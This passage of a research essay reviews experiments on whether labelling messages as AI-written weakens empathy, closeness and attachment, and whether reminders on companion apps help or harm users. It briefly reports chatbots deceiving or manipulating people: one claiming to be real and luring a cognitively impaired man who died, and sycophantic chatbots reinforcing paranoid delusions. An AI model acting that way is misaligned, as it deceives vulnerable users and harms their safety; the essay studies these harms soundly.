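On this view, automatic social responses should affect persuasion mainly where manners are involved. Ruth may be reluctant to contradict a companion that has been kind to her, and may enjoy its compliments even though she knows it compliments everyone. Neither response gives her a reason to believe what it says about sleep medication, though she might be less inclined to argue.

If social responses are automatic, a manipulative plea from an AI should still produce a pang in someone who recognises the tactic, just as a visitor on a glass floor trembles even though she knows it is safe. Recognising the tactic may help the person leave the conversation, but leaving will still take effort, and will do so again the next time.

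## Does the label "AI" weaken what people feel during a conversation?

People usually feel a little less in response to a message if they think an AI wrote it. Psychologists test this by giving two groups the same kind of message and telling one that a person wrote it and the other that an AI did, so a difference in feeling can't come from the wording. These experiments are the best evidence that knowing an AI is artificial affects people's feelings, and they give a rough idea of how much.

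### The same reply with a different author

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. People described an emotional situation from their own lives and received an AI-written reply. The researchers told some of them that a person had written it. Those participants rated the reply as more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions, than participants who thought it came from an AI. The result held across different reply lengths, delays and language models.

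Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, reports that in one of the nine studies, the human label raised ratings of empathy by 0.34 standard deviations and ratings of shared warmth, energy and trust by 0.43. These effects are fairly small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who believed the author was human would give the higher empathy rating about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

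Zhao, a doctoral researcher, repeated this study with a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Participants wrote about a recent emotional experience, then waited a minute while an AI or another person supposedly wrote a reply. The analysis included 272 of the 348 participants, and most of those excluded (66) had failed an attention check. Participants rated the reply's empathy at an average of 9.15 out of 10 if they thought a person had written it and 8.46 if they thought an AI had. This difference of 0.47 standard deviations was slightly larger than in the original study, but even the AI group found the reply very empathic.

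Psychologists often divide empathy into understanding what someone feels, sharing the feeling, and caring about the person. Rubin and colleagues found that the label mattered mainly for replies that emphasised sharing and caring. Zhao found clear differences in how much people thought the author shared their feelings and cared about them. The difference in how well they thought the author understood them was small and could be due to chance.

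This pattern makes sense if the label works by changing what people believe about the author. A reply like "You'd planned that visit for months, and she cancelled by text" shows that the author followed the story, whether a person or an AI wrote it, but "My heart aches for you" is only true if the author can feel something.

Some participants in the human group suspected that the other person had used an AI, although nobody had suggested this. Rubin and colleagues found that the more they suspected it, the less empathic they thought the reply was. But people may have become suspicious because the reply had not moved them. In Zhao's smaller sample, the pattern was weaker and could have been due to chance.

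### Getting to know a stranger

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised studies with 492 university students in Germany. The studies used a text version of the "Fast Friends Procedure", in which two strangers take turns answering increasingly personal questions. This is closer to getting to know someone than judging a single reply is.

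Each participant answered eight questions and read the partner's answer to each one. The researchers had collected the partners' answers in advance from six students in a laboratory, and from six imaginary students invented by PaLM 2, an older Google language model. They added waits of a few seconds to make the exchange seem live. Some participants got small talk, while others got "deep talk" about subjects such as their most treasured memory. Participants rated how close they felt to the partner by choosing from nine pictures of two circles, each with more overlap than the last. They did this after warm-up questions about names, homes and studies, and again at the end.

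| What participants thought the partner was | Topic | Who wrote the answers | Rise in closeness | Closeness at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Small talk | Humans | 1.13 | 4.33 |
| Human | Small talk | AI | 0.99 | 3.82 |
| Human | Deep talk | Humans | 1.07 | 3.85 |
| Human | Deep talk | AI | 1.33 | 4.48 |
| AI | Deep talk | Humans | 1.03 | 3.72 (average of both AI-label groups) |
| AI | Deep talk | AI | 1.02 | 3.72 (average of both AI-label groups) |

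When everyone thought their partner was human, people felt closer to the AI's characters than to the real students after deep talk. After small talk they felt closer to the students, but that difference could be due to chance. The AI's characters used more words about themselves, their emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who revealed more. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people hold back with strangers because confiding in them is risky, and that an AI doesn't face this risk.

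The AI label reduced average closeness after deep talk from 4.17 to 3.72. Closeness rose during the conversation by 1.21 steps when people thought their partner was human and by 1.03 when they thought it was an AI, or about 85% as much, though the true share could be anywhere from about two thirds to all. When an AI had actually written the answers, which makes them more like an AI companion's messages, closeness rose by 1.33 steps with the human label and 1.02 with the AI label, or about 77% as much.

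More than half of the final gap was already there after the warm-up questions. Subtracting each group's rise from its final score gives starting scores of 2.96 for people who expected a human and 2.69 for people who expected an AI. The label seems to have made people slightly cooler towards their partner from the start, and both groups then warmed at a fairly similar rate.

Outside experiments, an AI that is open about being artificial competes with real people. In deep talk, when participants knew what they were talking to, closeness rose by 1.02 steps with an AI and by 1.07 with real students. The AI's wording made up for most of the closeness lost to the label. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of such research, describes the same two opposing effects. People find AI's wording more empathic than human wording, but they find a text less empathic if they think an AI wrote it. The review adds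 that people still prefer empathy from humans, even when they have to wait for it.

Participants also wrote less to a partner they thought was an AI, about 182 words in total compared with 198, and people who wrote less felt less close. Kleinert and colleagues think the label made people less motivated to engage, but people may also have written less because they felt less close. The researchers had prepared the partner's answers in advance, so writing less did not change them. A companion app, however, bases its replies on what its user tells it, so if the label leads someone to say less, the replies may become less personal.

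### Experiments in which the label did little

*10 questions to fall in love with a chatbot* (Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues, 2026) found that the label had no significant effect on closeness or intimate interest. The researchers asked 307 people to imagine using a matchmaking service and to read ten answers from a potential partner's dating profile. An AI had written all of the answers, but some participants thought the partner was human and others thought it was an AI. Their reactions depended on how good and how human-like they thought the answers were more than on the label.

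Unlike participants in the German experiment, these participants didn't have to reveal anything about themselves. They only judged a profile, so it may have mattered less to them who or what had written it. They were also considering a romance rather than a friendship, and could have judged the profile mostly on how attractive its author sounded.

Chance could also explain the different results. If half of the 307 participants saw each label, a study of this size would miss an effect as small as the one in Germany about four times in ten. The finding about human-likeness doesn't establish cause and effect, because the researchers didn't assign people to read more or less human-like answers. Someone charmed by the profile might have called it human-like for that reason.

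*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) directly compared the effects of the label and the wording. The researchers used 100 pieces of advice to a friend whose relationship was in trouble, half written by people and half by GPT-4, and chose the ones that earlier readers had found most human-sounding. In the first experiment, the label made no clear difference to how 641 people rated the advice. But the researchers had already excluded 288 other people who couldn't recall who they had been told wrote it.

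They therefore ran a second experiment with 500 people, in which every page repeated who had supposedly written the advice, next to a picture of a person or a robot. People rated the quality of the advice 3.91 out of 5 when they thought humans had written it and 3.60 when they thought an AI had, a difference roughly twice as large as in the first experiment. They also thought supposed AI authors shared the friend's feelings less. But the wording still mattered about twice as much as the label, and people preferred GPT-4's advice whichever label it carried.

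The difference between the two experiments suggests that a label has more effect when people have it in mind, as Bores assumes in arguing for reminders. But this is weak evidence, because the experiments recruited different people. The participants were also reading advice meant for somebody else, and a reader who needs comfort might pay either more or less attention to who is offering it.

### When the label makes people feel better

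An AI label can also weaken unwanted feelings, such as the fear of being judged. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) asked 600 employed Americans to imagine arriving late for work at a university bookshop and played them a recording of a rude supervisor. The participants then wrote to either a coworker or an AI system about what had happened, and both groups heard the same recorded message of support.

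People who thought the support came from an AI were less afraid of being judged than those who thought it came from the coworker (an average of 3.00 compared with 3.45 on a scale from 1 to 5). They were also less anxious (3.19 compared with 3.73) and less stressed. An experiment with 1,099 people gave similar results when the supposed human was a stranger on a support hotline, so the fear wasn't just about having to face a colleague the next day.

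Raveendhran and Foulk collected these answers in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, from people imagining a bad day at work. In 2023 they had people describe a real unpleasant encounter and gave each of them one reply, from either GPT-3.5 or another participant. Those who wrote to the AI were again less afraid of being judged, but their mood, anxiety and stress were no better overall. The AI and human replies differed this time, so the human replies might have been better in ways that made up for the greater fear of being judged.

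In two later experiments, everyone talked to the same chatbot, but half thought it was a trained hotline worker. People who knew it was an AI were more likely to say it had been more empathic than they expected. Beforehand, participants had rated AI's capacity for empathy at 2.77 out of 7, compared with 6.18 for humans. A reply can easily exceed such a low expectation without seeming as empathic as a person's, so this result need not contradict Rubin and colleagues, who asked a different question.

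In the second of these experiments, people also thought the support was more effective when they knew it came from an AI, which is harder to explain. They were rating whether they could "count on this form of support" after future bad encounters, so they may have been thinking partly of how easy an AI is to reach. Others may have been disappointed by a hotline worker who wrote like a chatbot.

The label could therefore make it easier for Ruth to confide in her companion, even though it makes the app's sympathy less convincing. If she is ashamed of something she has done, she might tell the app before she tells her sister, because she thinks the app won't look down on her. Whether confiding in the app makes her more attached to it over several months is a separate question.

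### Pictures and poems by an AI

Labels also affect how much empathy people feel for someone in a picture. Petrova (2026), in *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works*, describes five experiments by Michael White and Rebecca Ponce de Leon with more than 1,500 participants. In the first, visitors to two art museums looked at images of suffering people, such as miners and survivors of natural disasters. An AI had made all the images, but half of the visitors thought they were by an artist called Jamie Kendricks. Visitors who thought the images were AI-made felt less empathy for the people shown. The second experiment found the same difference with paintings made by humans.

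The researchers think the label reduces awe and that less awe leads to less empathy. They found that people felt less awe when they thought a computer had written a poem, and that those who felt less awe also felt less empathy. But viewers may feel less for a disaster survivor in an AI-labeled painting because they doubt that she is real. If they think a human painted her, they may assume that she existed, or that the artist had at least met people like her. The AI label makes this assumption less likely.

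One of the experiments measured what people did as well as what they felt. Passers-by in an office lobby looked at a painting of disaster survivors, then could donate part of their payment to charity. Fewer donated if they thought an AI had made the painting. This is evidence that a label can affect behaviour, but it is not obvious that the label protected people from anything, since the charity would presumably have used the money just as well whoever had painted the picture.

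### Real and invented scenes

Researchers have also changed whether people think a scene is real, and some have measured bodily reactions as well as asking about feelings. In *The paradox of fiction*, Sperduti, Arcangeli and colleagues (2016) showed 29 young adults 36 silent clips, each about five seconds long. The word "real" or "fiction" appeared on the screen before each block of clips. Participants had learned that the fictional clips came from fake documentaries like *The Blair Witch Project*.

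On a scale from 0 to 7, participants rated their emotion at 5.48 for unpleasant clips labeled "real" and 5.02, about 92% as high, for those labeled "fiction". The label made no clear difference to what they felt about pleasant clips or to their skin conductance.

The label may have changed what people said about their feelings without changing how their bodies responded, but the two were measured during different viewings. The researchers recorded skin conductance when participants first watched the clips, and asked about feelings during a second viewing without labels. Many participants also seem to have doubted the fiction label. On a scale from 0 for real to 7 for fictional, they rated unpleasant "fiction" clips 2.15 on average, compared with 1.46 for "real" ones. If they had been sure that the clips were invented, both their feelings and their skin conductance might have been different.

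Makowski, Sperduti and colleagues (2019), in *Phenomenal, bodily and brain correlates of fictional reappraisal*, showed 33 people pictures described as either real or fictional. People reported weaker and less negative emotions for the pictures described as fictional. Their skin responses were also smaller, as was an electrical brain response that usually grows when a picture is emotionally important. However, their hearts slowed more. Hearts usually slow when people look at something unpleasant, so the fiction label doesn't seem to have weakened every bodily response.

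The effect may also depend on the emotion. Sperduti and colleagues mention an experiment by LaMarre and Landreville (2009) in which people felt more guilt after a documentary about the Rwandan genocide than after a fictional film about it, but about the same amount of disgust. A belief-based theory would predict this if guilt requires believing that real people suffered and disgust doesn't. But as *Buffering effect of fiction on negative emotions* (2024) points out, the two groups watched different films, so the documentary may simply have been better at making people feel guilty.

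The same article reports four new experiments in which people imagined either witnessing distressing scenes or watching them in a film. Those who imagined a film then reacted less strongly to a different set of distressing images. In the first experiment, however, the film group wrote about the main character's feelings, while the other group wrote about their own. The researchers later found that taking someone else's perspective also reduced negative emotion, though less than imagining a film did.

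### From a stranger to a companion

The participants in Germany spent about fifteen minutes with a partner they had never met, whereas Ruth has talked to her app for a year. Sperduti and colleagues found that clips that reminded people of their own lives produced stronger emotions, and that labeling those clips as fiction made less difference. If companions work in the same way, an AI label might weaken the effect of a stranger's sympathy more than the effect of a message about something that happened to Ruth last spring. This is only a guess, because a five-second clip is very different from a year of conversation.

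Most of the experiments also asked people to rate a reply or a conversation partner immediately afterwards. Those ratings don't measure whether the conversation affects people later. Someone might give a reply nine out of ten for empathy and never think about it again, or find a message flat and still open the app the next day.

The comparison with a supposed human is an even bigger problem. The 15% reduction in Germany is the difference between people who expected an AI and people who expected a person. Ruth never expected a person, so any effect the label has on her was probably there from her first evening. A notice tonight won't necessarily reduce her feelings by another 15%. To measure the notice's effect, researchers would have to take users who all know the companion is an AI and show the notice to only some of them.

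The result is more relevant to someone who finds out that a "woman" on a dating site was a chatbot. Even then, the experiment is only a rough guide, because its participants knew the supposed source before they began. Learning the truth after three months might cause anger or humiliation, which these studies did not measure.

### What the results mean for the four views

The belief-based view correctly predicts that people will feel less when they think an AI wrote a message, and that the difference will be larger for sympathy and care than for understanding. It also explains why people are less afraid that an AI will judge them. But it doesn't easily explain how much people still feel. People in Raveendhran and Foulk's experiments thought AI had little capacity for empathy, yet Zhao's participants rated the empathy of supposedly AI-written replies above eight out of ten. Either people think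 AI is more capable of empathy than they admit in general surveys, or much of their response doesn't depend on what they believe about AI.

Thought theory more easily explains the feelings that remain when people believe their partner is an AI, because a sympathetic reply can make someone imagine a sympathetic listener whether or not one exists. It can also explain why the label weakens those feelings, if people imagine an AI partner less vividly. Participants' shorter answers to the supposed AI are consistent with this, but none of these experiments measured how vividly people imagined their partner, so they can't show whether the label works by changing what people believe or what they imagine.

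The German results also fit the make-believe explanation quite well. PaLM 2 answered as invented students with their own memories, and people who knew an AI had written the answers still came to feel closer to its characters. They could have been enjoying fiction, but they could equally have been responding out of habit. The experiment ended too soon to show whether their feelings would have affected what they did afterwards, where the make-believe explanation would predict a difference.

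If social responses are automatic, the label should matter least in the first moments and more once people have had time to think. Zhao's participants waited a minute before they saw the reply, and the German students had to spend at least 25 seconds on each answer, so both groups had time to think about the source. Their first reactions could therefore still have been the same under either label. Skin measurements might have revealed such a similarity, but Sperduti and colleagues found no difference between labels, while Makowski and colleagues found one.

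Cova and Teroni's suggestion that different emotions rest on different mental states fits the results better than any of the four views alone. Some of what people feel in these experiments seems to depend on believing that somebody cares, and the label weakens that part. The rest may come from the thoughts a message brings to mind, or from relief at being able to say something without being judged. If the same holds for companion apps, knowing that the app is an AI should weaken the effect of "the evenings are lonely without you" more than that of "did your sister ever call back?"

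## Do reminders prevent attachment or strengthen it?

People can become attached to an AI companion while knowing that it is software. *A.I., All Too Human A.I* (Ciriello, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drew on 18 interviews, 93 survey responses and 166 social media posts from users of companions such as Replika. Half of the users saw the AI as a friend, 31% as a sexual partner and 19% as a counsellor, although they knew that they weren't confiding in a human. Such users already know what New York requires companions to remind them of. Supporters hope the reminders will weaken the attachment, but some researchers think they could strengthen it.

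### Grieving for software

In February 2023, Replika's owners removed the app's erotic role-play, and companions that had been flirtatious turned cold overnight. Users described grief and heartbreak on Reddit. One said it was like being in love with someone who then had a lobotomy. The company later let existing users go back to the earlier version. These users blamed a company for changing its software, so they plainly knew they were attached to an AI.

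*Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026), a study of posts in forums where users report bugs, considers whether users upset by changes to their companions are just customers angry at losing a feature. After an earlier update, in December 2020, wiped the conversational patterns that companions had built up with their users, the number of posts tripled and their tone became much more negative. The study argues that consumer dissatisfaction doesn't explain the language people used, which included 311 mentions of being "in love with" something or someone. That seems right, since few people write this way about a faulty product. But people who post about a bug are probably more upset than those who don't, so we can't tell from the posts how common such attachment is.

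*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a post by someone who had relied on one companion for more than a year while isolated and under stress, exchanging tens of thousands of messages with it. The user recognised throughout that the companion wasn't human, but when an update made it more distant, they felt rejected and manipulated, grieved for it and stopped using it.

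Some users know much more about their AI companion than that it is artificial. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analyses a Reddit community for people with AI partners, whose rules forbid discussion of whether AI is sentient. A quarter of the discussions were about falling in love, becoming attached or getting married. One member said her companion had to choose in every interaction between being Claude, a "helpful, harmless AI assistant", and being Aiden, her husband. She knew which model produced his messages and how its makers wanted it to behave, but still thought of him as her husband.

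### The case against reminders

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology at Michigan State University, made the case against reminders in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. Their opinion paper is called *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*. Higley (2026), in *How to signal chatbots aren't human*, interviewed Campos-Castillo about it, and UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* quotes both researchers. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

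1. People who are attached to a chatbot already know that it isn't human.
2. Some of them confide in it for that very reason, because they think a machine won't judge them, tease them or turn others against them.
3. Confiding deepens attachment.
4. Reminders may therefore fail to reduce attachment, and could even strengthen it.
5. Reminders may also make users sadder, and could endanger people who are already isolated.

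The first premise rests mostly on interviews and surveys such as the one by Ciriello and colleagues, but an experiment supports it too. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 509 people discussed a policy issue with a chatbot that carried no AI label. Afterwards, 98% of them said they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% remembered seeing an AI label that wasn't there. People evidently don't need a label to know what they are talking to, and they don't remember labels very well.

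Experimental evidence supports part of the second premise. Raveendhran and Foulk found that people were less afraid of being judged when they thought support came from an AI. But feeling safer doesn't always lead people to say more. The German students who thought their partner was an AI wrote slightly less than those who thought it was human. However, they were exchanging answers with a stranger and may not have had anything shameful to hide. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* reports that people sometimes disclose less to a counselling chatbot when it is made more human-like, as we would expect from the premise.

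Campos-Castillo bases the third premise on decades of research into human relationships. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) cites studies that followed chatbot users over time and found that their relationships with AI deepened as they disclosed more. But people also tell more to those they already feel close to, so it is hard to know whether the disclosure or the closeness came first.

In a randomised trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had about 2,000 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They assigned half to discuss their emotional and personal lives and half to debate government policy. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who discussed personal matters relied on the AI more than those who debated policy, by 7.2 points in the first week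 and 10.1 in the fourth.

In this trial, "reliance" meant wishing to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and having used its information or advice. Someone who spends a week discussing her career has more advice to act on than someone who spends it arguing about taxes. Kirk and colleagues do not list sadness when the week's conversations ended among the measures that personal conversation increased. The trial therefore shows that talking about oneself makes people rely on an AI more, but it is weaker evidence that doing so makes them attached.

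The fourth step is an inference with a gap. Suppose Ruth tells her companion app about a quarrel with her sister because she has known for a year that it won't gossip. A notice that the app is an AI gives her no new reason to trust it. It could lead her to confide more only by reminding her of something she wasn't thinking about, but it might equally remind her that nobody at the other end cares about the quarrel, and she might close the app.

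If reminders are useless because users already know they are talking to an AI, they shouldn't strengthen attachment either. They might still strengthen it by directing users' attention to that fact, but then they might also weaken it. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't contradict themselves, because they say only that reminders could be useless or could backfire, and the effect could differ between users. But their evidence that users know what they are talking to supports the claim that reminders have little effect much better than the claim that they backfire.

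The evidence for the fifth step is mainly what users say about themselves. The researchers mention a "bittersweet paradox", in which a chatbot comforts people but they are sad that it is artificial. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) reflected while confiding in a companion, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", and explained that there seemed to be no one else. Ciriello and colleagues found that users swung between connection and alienation, and struggled to forget that the AI was artificial.

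These accounts make it plausible that a reminder would hurt, but they don't describe what happened after one. The participant who was venting to an AI felt sad about it without a reminder, and her sadness seems to be less about the AI being software than about having nobody else to talk to. Other people are less troubled by the thought that they are talking to software. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* describes an experiment in which a participant said it felt amazing to have "someone (or something, I guess)" listen.

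Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also warn that reminders might increase the risk of suicide among very isolated users. They base this on individual cases, which can't show whether a reminder would have made a difference. Their warning is still a good reason to test reminders carefully, with support available, before sending them to millions of people.

### What a reminder could add to what users know

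Defenders of reminders can reply, as Bores does, that users know they are talking to an AI but often aren't thinking about it. Experiments by Festor and colleagues weakly support this reply, since a label seemed to matter more when it was repeated on every page.

If reminders work by redirecting attention, they should matter most when a user is absorbed in an emotional conversation. But according to UW-Milwaukee, the researchers think a reminder is most likely to cause distress at that point, at least if the user came to the chatbot because she was lonely. A fixed timer addresses neither concern, because the reminder could appear while someone is asking about pasta or just after she has described her father's funeral.

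A notice at the start of a conversation has the opposite problem, because a new user isn't attached yet. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that people can come to depend on general-purpose AI through routine use. They find its support better than they expected and more reliable than their friends', so they go back for more. In a survey Kirk and colleagues ran before their trial, 33% of participants had used AI for companship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and most of these had used general-purpose assistants. Someone who first opened ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet would have had little reason to think about a notice that it was an AI.

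The wording of a reminder may matter as much as its timing. Ruth already accepts that she isn't communicating with a human. New York left out of its law the sentence saying that the companion can't feel human emotion. If she read that sentence, she would learn that the companion that asked about her day doesn't care how it went. If anything in a reminder could weaken her attachment, this probably could, but it is also more likely to hurt her. *CompanionSim* (2026) cites two evaluations in which boilerplate disclaimers had limited effects in real use, so a stock phrase may neither weaken her attachment nor hurt her.

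Neither wording gives Ruth anyone else to talk to. *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction* applies a theory that people depend more on someone when they have fewer other sources of what that person provides. If the theory is right, Ruth could keep in mind that the app is artificial and still depend on it just as much. A message suggesting that she call her sister might help more, if her sister is available to talk.

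No published trial appears to have randomly assigned reminders to people using a companion app. Perhaps the closest is *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), in which 2,800 people discussed a dispute they had been in with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some saw no label. Others saw a banner above the chat saying "This chatbot is AI, not human", a warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, or the same warning with a description of the harm sycophancy can do. The labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced their view of the dispute.

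This weakens the assumption that a banner will change much. But the participants had only one short conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, and the researchers didn't measure attachment. A direct test would have to follow existing companion users for several months and compare reminders with both a neutral interruption and no message.

### What month-long trials found

Several longer trials of chatbot use didn't vary disclosure, but they show whether people who know they are talking to an AI become dependent on it within a few weeks.

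*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They measured emotional dependence on a 1-to-5 scale that covered distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

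In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that people using voice became less dependent than people using text. But they adjusted for how long people spent with the chatbot, and people spent longer with the voice chatbots. Adjusting for something that the type of chatbot affects can create a difference that the type of chatbot didn't cause. In a revised version from October 2025, they found that neither the type of chatbot nor the topic had a significant effect on dependence.

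People who chose to use ChatGPT more were more dependent on it at the end of the study. Heavy use may have made them dependent, but becoming dependent would also have led them to use it more. Most people showed little dependence. After the first week, the average score was 1.45 out of 5, and people talked to the chatbot for only about five minutes a day.

Kirk and colleagues varied how much the AI tried to form a relationship. They found a pattern in a language model's internal activity that made the model behave more like a friend, then added or subtracted different amounts of this pattern to make five versions. The warmest version expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in the user. The coldest was formal and distant.

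Each Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. People who used the warmer versions rated their sadness 6 points higher out of 100 than people who used the colder ones. Sadness also rose by an average of about 2 points a week over the month, and more steeply with the warmer versions. Most of this rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

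Participants came to enjoy the warmer versions less over the month. They initially rated them 11 points more engaging than the colder versions, but only 4 points more by the end. For 23% of participants, sadness at parting rose while enjoyment fell, which the researchers treat as a possible early sign of dependence. The warmer versions also didn't improve people's emotional or social health.

At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% accepted. Among people in a separate trial who had talked to the AI only once, the odds of saying goodbye were about half as high. The researchers hadn't randomly divided people between the two trials, so the comparison is only suggestive. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity, but those who said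 goodbye had also reported much more sadness at parting than those who didn't (65.6 points compared with 35.9).

Participants knew they were talking to an AI. They also got a reminder of sorts each Friday, when they answered a question about being sad that "my conversations with the AI" had finished for the week. Their sadness still rose, but because everyone read the same question, nobody can tell whether it would have risen faster without the word "AI".

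After a month with the warmer versions, people also became more inclined to believe that AI systems are really conscious and have feelings, by about 5 points out of 100 compared with people who had the colder versions. A single conversation didn't have this effect. Most participants still thought AI wasn't conscious, but the result suggests how a user could gradually stop seeing "this is an AI" as a reason for detachment. She would still agree with the notice, but her idea of what an AI is would have changed.

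The warmest version was less engaging than the moderately warm one and produced less attachment. According to the researchers, typical commercial models released in 2025 were closest to the moderately warm version. A company might therefore reduce attachment by making its companion less warm. Participants came to like the colder versions more as the month went on, so people seem to get used to the change.

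Daily use doesn't always turn into a habit. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for 21 days. Four weeks after the study ended, only 14 of the 65 people from the chatbot group who answered a follow-up survey had used the chatbot again, while 40 of the 65 in the word-game group had played word games again. The participants hadn't sought out a companion, unlike most of the people who grieved for their Replikas.

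UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. UBC News' 2026 article of the same title reports that students who had texted a person were the most likely to continue after the study, followed by those who had used the chatbot and then those who had kept a journal.

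Chatbots may also leave people with fewer alternatives. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a large group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The whole group numbered 12,365, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. Those who talked to an AI became lonelier than the others and ate more dinners alone. The trial didn't test whether they also became attached to the AI, but if dependence grows as alternatives shrink, eating more dinners alone would be a step towards it.

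### Why surveys of users cannot settle the question

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo point out that users who know a chatbot isn't human become attached anyway. Knowing therefore isn't enough to prevent attachment in everyone, though it may still have some effect.

Knowing that a companion is an AI might still protect people who become attached to it, since they might be even more attached if they thought it was human. This is a real possibility, because the German students felt somewhat less close to a partner they thought was an AI. Similarly, seat belts can work even if a hospital finds that all its injured drivers were wearing them, because without belts those drivers might have had worse injuries, and others might have died.

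Surveys of companion users can't rule out that knowing a companion is artificial affects attachment, because nearly everyone surveyed knows it. That shared knowledge can't explain why some users are devoted to their companion and others barely care. Researchers can compare users with many friends to users with few. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, did this with 1,131 users of Character.AI and found that those with fewer close contacts were slightly more likely to say they used it mainly for companionship. Researchers can't make a similar comparison for knowing the companion is artificial, because there is no comparable group of users who think Character.AI is staffed by humans.

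Surveys and interviews also miss people who stopped using companion apps. If a hundred people downloaded one, ninety might find that they can't feel much for a machine and delete it within a week, while the other ten became attached. A researcher who interviewed only those ten would learn that they all know it is an AI and love it anyway. She might conclude that knowing makes no difference, even though it kept the other ninety from becoming attached. Nobody knows whether the real numbers are similar.

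Users do differ in how often they think about the companion being artificial, and in whether they believe an AI can feel. Researchers could ask about both, but a link between either one and attachment would be hard to interpret. A user might be attached because she believes the app cares, or she might have come to believe it because she is attached. The trial by Kirk and colleagues shows that talking to a warm AI can change such beliefs.

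Following users for longer helps only a little in separating cause from effect. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, researchers followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who used social chatbots more felt more isolated later, and people who felt less connected to others went on to use chatbots more. The two results came from different measures of loneliness, and something else in people's lives, such as a divorce, might explain both.

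### When the knowledge is missing or fails

Most adults know that a companion app is artificial, but some users don't, and others lose sight of it. Reminders might seem most useful to these two groups, who would learn something from them.

A young child may agree that a companion is an AI without understanding what follows from that. She knows that her teddy bear isn't a person, but may still worry that it will be lonely while she is at school. A companion, unlike the bear, can tell her that it was lonely. Most of the trials and interviews about companions have involved adults, so we can only guess how a six-year-old would respond to a reminder. Reminders are written for someone who can read, knows what "AI" means and can use the information to calm down. If she can't do these things, limiting what the companion may say to her seems safer than explaining what it is.

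Teenagers are more like adults in this respect. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) studies accounts of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots. One user described repeatedly reminding a character of things it had forgotten. Others noticed that a model update had changed a companion's personality. People with these complaints know they aren't talking to a human. Some also judged themselves for depending on a chatbot or faced disapproval from others, so a notice every three hours might give them another reason to feel ashamed.

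Some adults believe a companion that claims to be real. Luria mentions a cognitively impaired man who died after a fall on his way to meet a chatbot, which had told him it was real and invited him to an apartment in New York City. Identity disclosure is supposed to correct this false belief, but the chatbot would have kept contradicting the notice, and he may have trusted the chatbot more. Preventing chatbots from claiming to be real would remove the contradiction.

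Delusions are harder to correct because they tend to persist despite contrary evidence. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes how a chatbot might make a delusion worse. A user mentions a suspicion, such as that his colleagues are plotting against him. The chatbot, whose training rewards agreeable answers, replies as if it might be true. He treats this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and writes back with more certainty, which shapes the chatbot's next reply.

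To test this idea, the researchers ran 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of a language model played a worried employee and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. The simulation shows how a chatbot might respond to paranoia, but because no humans took part, it doesn't show how a patient would respond to the chatbot. Two of the researchers also work in British mental health clinics, where they have seen similar patterns in people developing psychosis or mania.

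A reminder that the chatbot is an AI wouldn't necessarily weaken such a delusion. The man who suspects his colleagues may trust the chatbot because he thinks a machine has no reason to take sides. Someone who believes that an AI has awakened and chosen him would agree that he isn't talking to a human, and might see the reminder as the company's attempt to silence the AI.

These beliefs can also develop after a person has started using a chatbot. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. Such a user might understand the first notice, then a month later read the same words as part of the delusion. By that point he probably needs the chatbot to stop agreeing with him, and another person to notice that something is wrong.

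## Does knowing the source limit persuasion?

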